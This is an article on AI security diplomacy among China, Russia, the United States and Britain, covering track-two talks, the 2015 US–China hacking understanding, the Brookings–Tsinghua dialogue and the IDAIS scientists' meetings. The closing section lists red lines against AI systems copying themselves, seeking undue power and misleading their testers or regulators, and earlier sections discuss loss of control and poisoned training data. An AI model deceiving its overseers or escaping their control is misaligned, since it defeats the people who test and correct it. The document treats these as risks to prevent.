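# AI security dialogue between China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom

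## The four states, their interests and the kinds of dialogue

China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom are four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and four of the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. France is the fifth in both groups, and diplomats call the five the P5. All four governments treat artificial intelligence as a source of military and economic power, and officials in each worry about misuse and accidents. A terrorist group could use a model to help make a pathogen. Criminals or a rival's spies could use one to break into a power grid. Faulty software could mislead an officer reading radar data during a nuclear crisis. The term "AI security" covers dangers like these, both to states and between them.

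The four states compete over AI but also discuss its dangers, though seldom all together. Experts began unofficial talks before the governments held official ones. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, but no treaty limits what AI any of the four states may build.

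### Who sits in the room

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In track one, officials speak for their governments and can commit them. Track two brings together academics, scientists and former officials, who have no authority to commit a government. In track one-and-a-half, serving officials, usually attending in a private capacity, meet outside experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that runs many such meetings, cites a China–US nuclear dialogue that ran from 2004 to 2019 as an example of track one-and-a-half. NTI's own meetings of American and Russian specialists on cyber threats to nuclear weapons count as track two.

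In practice the categories overlap. In *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Segal (2022) counts at least nine rounds of cybersecurity talks between an American and a Chinese think tank, starting in 2009. Officials from the FBI, the US Defense Department, China's police ministry and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sat in on them.

People at an unofficial meeting can suggest an idea without their government having to take responsibility for it, and they can keep meeting when official contact has stopped. But nothing they agree binds anyone, and the wrong people may attend. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, complained that most participants in US–China track two talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military. Few were scientists or company engineers who know how the systems work.

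The standard example of unofficial talks feeding official ones is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian fishing village where 22 scientists met in 1957. Seven were American, three Soviet, two British and one Chinese. According to the organisation's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, everyone attends as a private individual. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists devised the "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would record seismic activity to detect nuclear tests. British Pugwash (2025) credits that meeting with some influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but this overstates its role. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the kind the boxes were meant to detect, because the governments could not agree on inspections.

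Missile defence is the better-documented case. In the 1960s American scientists came to think that missile interceptors would make both countries less safe. A rival could counter them cheaply by building more warheads. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defences might stop the other side's weakened reply. The Americans took this argument to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and at smaller meetings that grew out of it. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which relies largely on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, describes how the head of the Soviet delegation went from deeply sceptical in January 1964 to more sympathetic later that year. Some of the Soviet scientists had access to their country's leaders. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each of them to two defensive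 sites, reduced to one in 1974.

The scientists' role in this is uncertain. Rani found very little evidence that they put the case to Soviet leaders directly, and thinks it about as likely as not that the leaders' advisers had already decided missile defence was unworkable, in which case the leaders gave up almost nothing by accepting a limit. The case does suggest that unofficial talks can bring an argument to people whom a closed government listens to, at a moment when that government wants an agreement for other reasons. Even Soviet control of the delegation may have helped, since Evangelista believes that one of the Soviet participants was a KGB agent, who could have passed the argument on in a report to the security services. The case does not support the common claim that unofficial talks generate new ideas, because the Americans arrived with theirs already formed.

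### What each of the four wants

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, come mainly from the United States and China. As of March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), and the two countries had swapped first place several times since early 2025. The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025 and China produced 30 (The Next Web, 2026). Private investment that year was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures leave out state money, which matters more in China.

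American officials fear losing that lead to a military rival. They accuse Chinese firms of closing the gap by theft and by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They prefer direct talks with Beijing and joint positions with allies, and they have resisted writing new rules at the UN. Segal recalls a State Department official saying before a 2017 round of UN talks on cyberspace, "We don't need a continual norms machine."

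Chinese officials fear containment. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Kimmel, a former US diplomat, noted in 2026 that Chinese state media accuse Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. China favours the United Nations, where it and Russia proposed a code of conduct for information security in 2011, but Segal writes that Chinese officials often treated bilateral cyber talks as a bargaining point, to offer or withdraw according to the state of the relationship.

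Russia has no frontier AI model. Its best-known systems, from the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, mostly serve the home market, and Western sanctions since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine restrict its supply of advanced chips. Russia still matters because it and the United States hold by far the largest nuclear arsenals, and because its diplomats are good at UN procedure. When a small UN expert group on cyber rules failed to agree in 2017, Russia proposed an open-ended working group on the same questions, and the resolution passed. The Russian government's fears show in an agreement it signed with China in May 2015. Wang (2016), in *China's Alternative Roles in Countering International Economic Cyber Espionage*, quotes the two governments' promise to counter technologies that may "destabilize the internal political and socio-economic atmosphere". Russian diplomats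 object to rules that Western states draw up among themselves, and to the American practice of publicly naming state hackers.

Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, is based in the United Kingdom but belongs to an American company. British influence rests more on expertise and the ability to bring people together. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models from foreign companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts British public contracts for AI at $1.6 billion over 2013–2024, the most in Europe, with more than a quarter of that in 2024. In this position, the United Kingdom has to worry chiefly about systems that others build and who gets to use them. Its long-running complaint against both Russia and China is about hacking.

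A government's fears are harder to document than its arsenal, because its statements show what it wants others to think it fears. Any short summary of those fears involves some guesswork.

| | United States | China | Russia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Narrow lead | Close behind | Well behind; short of advanced chips | Strong in research and testing; main laboratory American-owned |
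| Nuclear status | One of the two largest arsenals | Smaller but growing; pledges never to strike first | One of the two largest arsenals | Smallest of the four, carried on submarines |
| Preferred forum | Direct talks with China; joint positions with allies | United Nations; direct talks when relations allow | UN bodies open to all members | Summits and technical work with allies, at times with China |
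| Main fear | Losing the lead to a military rival | Containment | Western superiority; interference in domestic politics | Misuse of systems built elsewhere |
| Main complaint | Chinese hacking and distillation | US export controls and US hacking | Sanctions; rules made without it; public accusations | Russian and Chinese hacking |

### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

The four states also distrusted one another over missiles, yet they signed treaties about them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked because radars and launchers are large, take years to build and show up on satellite photographs, so each government could count the other's without asking permission. A trained AI model is harder to monitor because it is a file that its owner can copy, move abroad or keep in a second version hidden from inspectors. Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show what its computers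 are running. The United States alone has 5,427 data centres, by The Next Web's count, while the missile treaty eventually allowed each side only one missile-defence site.

Companies, rather than governments, built most of these systems. Stanford HAI estimates that American public spending on AI contracts and grants totalled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, roughly a fourteenth of what private investors invested in 2025 alone. An official who signs an agreement on AI therefore makes promises on behalf of companies whose work the government may only partly understand. The other side has to judge both whether the government intends to keep the agreement and whether it can make its companies comply.

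A nuclear warhead has no civilian use, so a treaty can limit warheads without affecting the rest of the economy. AI is harder to limit this way because the same system can have both civilian and military uses. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair will find the same flaws for an attacker, and a system that sorts satellite images for farmers can sort them for artillery. Whether a state had broken a ban on military use would depend on what people later did with a tool that both sides agree is legitimate.

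Inspection can also expose commercial and sometimes military secrets. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer would have to let outsiders question it at length or examine how it was developed, and a large enough collection of the model's answers could be used for distillation. Cyber officials face a similar problem. Segal explains that the United States long hesitated to name Chinese hackers in public partly because doing so would reveal American technical methods.

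Hardware is a partial exception, since advanced chips are physical objects made in few factories and large data centres draw a great deal of power. Some proposals start with hardware, including one Kimmel describes, called Plan A, under which the United States and China would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel objects to it on political grounds. Chinese officials may see such an offer as a covert way to hold their country back, and they have been reluctant to accept the openness that older arms control required. China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel expects the same attitude on AI.

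### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already tried an agreement about conduct inside computers. For years American companies had lost business secrets to hackers whom US officials and security firms traced to the Chinese state. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published evidence against Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five PLA officers, and China responded by suspending the two countries' cyber working group. By the summer of 2015 the press was reporting that the Obama administration was ready to impose sanctions, which would have overshadowed President Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington. The Chinese leadership sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate, and the two presidents announced the agreement on 25 September.

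Item 48 of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) records the two governments' promise not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The qualification about intent came from a distinction that American officials had pressed for years between stealing secrets to help a company, which they called illegitimate, and spying for national security, which they regarded as normal.

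A government whose hackers copy the design of a jet engine breaks the 2015 promise between the United States and China if the file goes to a maker of airliners, but not if it goes to an air force. The intrusion looks the same to the victim either way, and only the government behind it knows where the file went. The two sides named nobody to decide such cases. They created a ministerial dialogue, to meet twice a year, and a hotline, but gave them the job of reviewing how promptly each side answered the other's requests for help with investigations. The presidents also described the promise differently. In The American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama speaks of theft "for commercial advantage", while Xi, in translation, renounces online theft of intellectual property without mentioning its purpose.

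Brookings' *To hack, or not to hack?*, a commentary from soon after the summit, listed four ways in which China might keep to the wording of the agreement and still collect secrets. Its leaders might not count the PLA as part of "the government". They might keep hacking companies and call it economic research, as American agencies do when they look for bribery abroad. They might send human agents, or they might buy the firms. The commentary also predicted that private security companies would have to check compliance.

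*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security firm FireEye, reviewed 72 groups that the firm suspected of operating from China or in support of Chinese state interests. Segal reports that network intrusions by these groups fell from sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. FireEye sells protection against hackers and has no obvious reason to invent a decline, so the fall was probably real, at least among intrusions that defenders could see. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the September 2015 summit, and it still caught 13 groups inside corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. It is unclear whether those 13 groups broke the promise. FireEye's Laura Galante told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was difficult to know whether intruders worked for the state and whether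 their motives were economic or military.

The lull ended. In March 2018 the US government published a 215-page report that cited multiple cases of continued theft but gave no specifics about them, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He added that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, as Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. China had made a nearly identical promise to the United Kingdom in October 2015. In December 2018 British officials joined American officials in blaming hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security for a campaign against firms that run other companies' computer systems.

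Segal gives two American accounts of the bargain. In the first, Chinese leaders had already decided to move hacking from the PLA to the more skilled Ministry of State Security. They presented the planned lull as a concession, but meant only to stop getting caught. In the second, they kept the bargain until the Trump administration's tariffs and technology bans left them little to gain from it. The early start of the decline in hacking favours the first account, but it also fits a third, in which the indictments of May 2014 caused the decline before anyone negotiated. FireEye suspected a mixture of military reform, public exposure and American pressure.

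In a Chinese account of the dispute, Wang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, writes that China regards all cyber espionage as unacceptable and so never accepted the American distinction between good and bad spying. Wang argues that the accusers could trace an attack to China but could not show that the government had ordered it, or how a stolen secret got from an army unit to a factory. Security firms and intelligence agencies also had reasons to exaggerate. Obama repeatedly cited a worldwide loss of $1 trillion, an estimate from the security company McAfee, which later cut it to $100 billion. Chinese officials could also point to Edward Snowden's disclosures that American intelligence had broken into the network of the Chinese company Huawei. But Wang also calls the Chinese government's own replies "consistent but evasive".

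Chinese officials have since made the same accusation against the United States. In December 2024, CyberScoop reported, a Chinese cyber agency accused American intelligence of breaking into two Chinese technology firms to steal trade secrets, the offence described in the 2015 promise. In March 2025, the spokesman Lin Jian called the United States the world's number one "hacking empire" in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025). The two sides cannot always agree on what their officials have said to each other in private. American media reported that, at a meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials had hinted that China was responsible for intrusions into US infrastructure. Lin called the story "complete disinformation" in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on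 U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025).

### Trust and shared interest

Kimmel blames the failure of 2015 on the word "intent", because neither government trusted the other to judge it, and expects the same problem with AI. Many of the proposed phrases have a similar weakness. For example, Xi's call in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI could mean protecting users from a dangerous system or protecting Chinese technology from foreigners.

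Trust here means relying on the other side's word when it can't be checked. Acting on a shared interest requires less than that. Two governments that both fear bioterrorism can each tighten controls on their own models, and each benefits whatever it thinks of the other. They can also warn each other, as long as the warnings reveal little. If Segal's second account of the hacking is right, the 2015 understanding was based on interest from the start and lapsed when that interest ended.

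Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for official US–China talks, to find out where the two countries' interests on AI overlap. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six came from AI safety work and unofficial dialogues. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined the scores for value and feasibility, the leading topics were chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The sample is small and drawn mostly from one diplomat's contacts, but the list leans towards dangers that come from outside both governments, where neither has to trust the other's intentions.

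Shared interests do not by themselves keep a channel open. Climate change threatens both China and the United States, but China suspended their climate talks, along with military talks, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

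## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

Unofficial talks can survive a break of that kind. One series on AI has run since October 2019, through a pandemic and two changes of American president. In it, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing bring together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

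### Founders, funders and meetings

Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue while at Brookings, dates the idea to about 2018. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had recently shown how fast AI was improving, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. At an event transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Meserole said the founders feared that each country would build up its military AI because the other was doing so, and that a misunderstanding could then lead to a war neither wanted. They began with two countries because they believed the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had also started between two powers and expanded from there.

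According to Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, the talks came about after Tsinghua held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum, a security conference, in July 2019. Brookings staff then approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about a dialogue between China and the United States. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the project, traces it instead to his own conversation with an unnamed senior leader. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, also provided money.

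Fu led the first Chinese team. John Allen, then president of Brookings and a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, led the American one. Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, later took over from Allen. After the first meeting in Beijing, the teams met in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Some of the Chinese scholars already had to join the second meeting by video, according to CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020). There had been 11 rounds by January 2025. The table lists six of the 14 rounds.

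| Round | Date | Place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2019 | Beijing | AI-enabled weapons |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | First research findings |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | Online | Further findings on AI-enabled weapons |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six terms of a glossary |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Tiers of AI risk; loss of control; non-state actors; nuclear weapons |
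| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control; non-state actors; nuclear and biological security |

The agenda has widened from weapons to AI in general. More than 30 people attended the Dubai round and worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks by severity, according to CISS's notice of the thirteenth round (2025). Three months later, more than 40 attended a meeting in Munich, much of which dealt with how people might lose control of an AI system and how to prevent it (CISS, 2026).

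### How a round works

Much of the work happens before the meetings. For the third round, according to CISS (2020), small groups studied separate questions and exchanged written findings, which the full meeting then discussed. In the early rounds each side also wrote memos on how AI systems fail, and Meserole thinks these had the most effect. Officers who believe that their rivals don't understand how unreliable AI can be and will rush it into service have a reason to skip their own safety checks to keep up. A memo in which the rival's experts describe the same failures weakens that reason, though it doesn't show that the rival's generals have read it.

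The teams also work through scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, started with short hypothetical cases about the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, disinformation made with AI and, early on, the use of AI in a nuclear crisis. She wrote them so that a reader could not tell which country had made the mistake, which let participants discuss an accident without having to defend their own armed forces. At later in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team in games about a conventional war that escalates after an AI error. The two sides take turns writing the scenarios. Schneider found the choice of subject informative because it showed what each side considered most dangerous.

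The organisers said nothing in public for more than a year so that participants would not have to perform for audiences at home. They also set aside time for dinners and private conversation. Meserole believes the acquaintances made at the first two meetings helped the group through the years when it met online. On the Chinese side, Xiao says, CISS draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, who meet among themselves between rounds.

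### What the teams have published

The two heads of delegation published the first results in December 2020. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes four subjects: targets that AI-enabled weapons should never attack, human oversight of those weapons, limits on the data used to train them, and the role the two countries should play in making international rules. On data, the teams asked whether states should promise not to corrupt one another's training data. An attacker who inserted false examples could cause a weapon to mistake a civilian target for a military one.

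Both teams affirmed that the talks should continue, that humans should oversee AI-enabled weapons, and that such weapons should comply with existing international law, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep force proportionate. These conclusions were modest, and Allen stressed that they were the experts' own views. The more specific proposals came from the Chinese side. Fu reported a suggestion to grade weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify what role a human must play at each. At a forum in Beijing the same month, Chinese experts proposed a "traffic light" rule to confine AI-enabled weapons to fully identified military targets (CISS, 2020). Fu considered a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons too hard to negotiate.

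The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of glossaries, though participants and journalists often call them a single shared glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American experts' definitions, which draw on US government documents where possible, and CISS publishes a Chinese counterpart. The teams set the definitions side by side, without negotiating common wording, so that readers could see where the two countries mean different things by the same term. Xiao said the P5's example encouraged the teams, as the P5 had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

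The American definition of "meaningful human control" has three parts. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must ensure that operators can control the weapon effectively. The Pentagon's rule, which the glossary also quotes, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". This is looser, because a commander can argue that the appropriate level is low in a fast battle. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, cited meaningful human control as a term on which the teams tried to understand their differences as well as look for consensus.

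In the same work, Chinese participants were more doubtful than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across most mental tasks) would arrive soon. At the 2025 event, Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar on the Chinese team, said the current technical approach would not lead to it. Xiao added that scientists in China argue fiercely about this. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs mattered more than who was right, because a leader who thinks a machine has reached that level may let it make decisions about war.

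In a later format, one participant proposes an idea and members of both teams reply. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson divides a military crisis caused by AI into four phases: a technical fault or dangerous decision, the machine's action, the damage, and the response of the state that suffers it. Sisson then asks which causes governments should address first. Ranking them by risk would require estimating how probable each one is, and there is no accepted way to do that.

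Kahl's reply offers measures the two countries could explore despite this uncertainty. Their armed forces could notify each other of exercises with drone swarms. The two countries could also promise never to use AI to imitate each other's official messages or disrupt each other's nuclear command systems, and to have a human approve any use of weapons when their ships or aircraft meet in peacetime. Kahl concedes that compliance would be hard to check, because an observer can rarely tell whether a drone or satellite has AI software on board. Sun Chenghao of CISS adds that human control is often a formality, with a person merely approving what the machine has chosen. The two sides returned to the subject in September 2026 with Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, a pair of American and Chinese essays.

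### Chan and Qi on terrorists and criminals

An exchange about non-state actors shows how far the two teams agree. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan writes for the American side that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that outperform nearly all human programmers. A small group could use them to attack a bank or a power company, or to get step-by-step help with a biological weapon.

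Chan makes three proposals. The United States and China could agree on common limits on what their models will do in cyber, chemical and biological matters, so that a terrorist could not get from a Chinese model what an American one refuses to provide. They could share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including their prompts. They could also set up a hotline, in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack look like the other's work.

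Qi Haotian, replying for the Chinese side, agrees that the threat is real and that the two countries have a special responsibility for it. Qi also endorses Chan's three areas of cooperation and writes that preventing misuse is not a concession to a rival. But Qi wants to start smaller, and suggests as first steps that each country adopt similar safeguards in parallel, that regulators and research institutes hold limited technical exchanges, and that experts work through scenarios in track-two talks. These first steps do not include the hotline or the sharing of information about suspects.

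The deeper difference concerns economic development. Qi insists that safeguards must not hold back legitimate uses of AI or widen the gap between richer and poorer countries, and should not broadly limit the spread of AI. Chan sets no such conditions. Qi does not mention US export controls on chips, but these conditions would be hard to reconcile with them, because the controls are meant to slow the spread of advanced AI to China. An American official could therefore agree with everything Qi writes about terrorists and still reject these conditions.

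Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese contributor, makes the point more directly by asking governments to avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes". Zheng also argues that an agreement between two countries would not be enough, because criminals would move to the least regulated systems elsewhere. Zheng therefore wants the United Nations to address the problem. The American Michael O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but doubts they will suffice while the major powers use advanced technology against one another. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence that both can accept, a suggestion that neither Chinese author takes up.

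### The case for track two and the doubts

David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, defended the dialogue in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast released in July. Edelman argued that experts can explore policy ideas while their governments keep "total deniability", so officials can adopt what they like and disown the rest. Officials also lack the time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each question, so they depend on outsiders for that work. Hass said that after seven years he had learned to expect "jagged" progress, with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then a sudden advance.

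Both are participants. Edelman said that track two could never have more access than official talks and could at best supply better ideas. He also said the dialogue rested on mutual interest rather than trust. Xiao, however, had called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" in the exchange with Sisson. By September 2026 she had moved closer to Edelman's position, at least in the title of an article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

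Hass acknowledged that he had met scepticism about track two inside and outside government. One reason is that the participants lack authority. When a journalist asked the panel in 2025 how the American and Chinese approaches to military AI differed, Schneider said that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either side's military. She added that the United States had published its policies, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable statements from China. Years of talks had not produced them. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan, a contributor to the dialogue, says official talks matter because they bring "buy-in from Beijing", a signal from the top that the subject is open for discussion.

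Another doubt is whether the Chinese experts are independent. Fu had also chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, as Gardels notes in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. The Chinese team in 2020 included an engineer from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics, and the secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. Experts from the PLA's National Defense University attended a CISS meeting on AI cooperation with the United States in May 2026, according to CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026).

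The American team has also had close ties to its government, since a retired general and a former senior Pentagon official have led it. The two sides differ more in what they publish. In the June 2026 collection, Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" and makes no comparable demand of Beijing. Yet Chinese participants disagreed openly about artificial general intelligence. An American listener can probably learn more from them about technical judgements than about the faults of Chinese policy. Their closeness to the state also makes them better messengers than an independent scholar whom no Chinese official listens to, though such a scholar could speak more freely. The Soviet government's control of its Pugwash delegation may have helped the case against missile defence for the same reason.

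The talks may also become an end in themselves. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warns that official talks without clear goals could become a ritual. Unofficial talks run the same risk. The teams began by asking which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack, and about five years later Sun was still urging the two countries to agree on which military uses of AI are off limits. Supporters could use Hass's account of sudden advances to excuse any number of fruitless meetings, because they can always say that the next advance is coming. Sisson writes that the aim is to prepare ideas for "when the time is right", which sets no deadline for judging whether the effort has failed.

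### Whether the ideas reached the two governments

The strongest claim of influence concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* had already listed that position among the expert teams' common understandings in April 2024. At the event two months after the presidents met, Kahl said the group was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle, without claiming credit for it, but Forrest traced the agreement to the publication of the glossary.

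Forrest's account does not fit what happened on the American side. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use of AI* (2024) notes that the US government declared in 2022 that humans must take part in all critical decisions on nuclear use. The United States made a similar commitment with the United Kingdom and France the same year, two years before the glossary appeared. Kahl was in charge of Pentagon policy at the time and joined the dialogue later, so the principle may have passed from the US government to the experts. The American scientists who argued against missile defence in the 1960s had also formed their case before they arrived.

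China's agreement is harder to explain. In July 2024 the Diplomat article argued that Beijing had little incentive to accept the principle, because the United States would be giving up nothing new. Xi accepted it four months later. The dialogue may have helped, because the Chinese team had discussed the wording with Americans and included people who could advise officials on it. But the two governments had held their own talks on AI that May, and other groups of experts were discussing the same subject, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded China's leaders.

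After the presidents' statement, the governments clearly influenced the experts. CISS reports that at the thirteenth round the teams built on the presidents' agreement when they discussed AI and nuclear weapons. Xiao and Sun both cite the agreement in their essays as a precedent for further cooperation.

Fu and Allen called for official talks on AI in December 2020, and the two presidents endorsed such talks in November 2023. By then ChatGPT had made AI a concern for governments everywhere, so the presidents may well have acted without prompting from the experts. Brookings wrote in 2024 that the teams had worked discreetly, in part to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. If so, their work had limited effect. Hass calls the Biden administration's one round of official talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

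In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, similar to the hotline Chan had proposed. Before Chan's proposal, they had already agreed on a hotline in their 2015 understanding on hacking.

Participants may have carried ideas from the dialogue into government. Li Chijiang, then secretary-general of the arms control association, was on the Chinese team in 2020. An official of the same name, a deputy head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese delegation to a later summit on military AI in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. If this is the same person, a participant in the dialogue now helps handle military AI for the Chinese government.

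There is better evidence that the dialogue maintained contact. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) quotes Xiao's view that scholars should prepare for future risks while governments are not ready to discuss them directly. After their official meeting on AI in May 2024, the two governments did not hold another for more than two years, but the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met at least three times in that period.

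## Other expert dialogues between China and Western countries

Foreign policy and defence specialists lead the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. In October 2023, a group of computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) to discuss the danger that advanced AI could help cause mass deaths or escape human control. Tsinghua's centre, CISS, started a separate series with Europeans on military AI. An older US–China series on autonomous weapons met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official talks.

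### The scientists' meetings

Four professors convened the first IDAIS meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs the series and takes no money from AI companies, according to the web page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

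| Place | Date | Partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England | October 2023 | Ditchley Foundation and two AI safety groups | Registration and audit of advanced models |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans; proof of safety |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive people |
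| London | April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattack and biological misuse by non-state actors |

According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (Tsinghua AIR), more than 20 people from China, North America, Britain and the rest of Europe attended the three-day meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and some of them signed a joint statement. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, shortly before the British government's AI summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. Four worked at Chinese institutions, and one, Sana Khareghani, had run the British government's Office for AI.

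The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of developers. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also called for red lines, without yet naming any, and wanted any system that crossed one to be shut down at once, along with all its copies. Nobody could shut down every copy of an open-weight model, because its developer has published it for anyone to download and run.

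### The Beijing red lines

The scientists wrote the list itself in Beijing five months later. The dialogues' web page shows 25 signatories, including Fu Ying, who led the first Chinese team in the Brookings talks, and the Oxford scholars Toby Ord and Robert Trager. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, also signed. The *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes and tracks AI safety work, describes a trip in July 2025 as apparently his first to China, so he probably took part from abroad.

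IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which the signatories called a partial list:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
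- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other four lines, or how likely it is to do so.

The other red lines depend on the one against deception, since a system that could fool its testers would pass every other test. Three of the five concern what a system can do, even if it never does it. Developers would therefore have to show that a system lacks an ability, which is harder than showing that it behaves well. The signatories accepted this and placed the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave room for argument about where each line lies.

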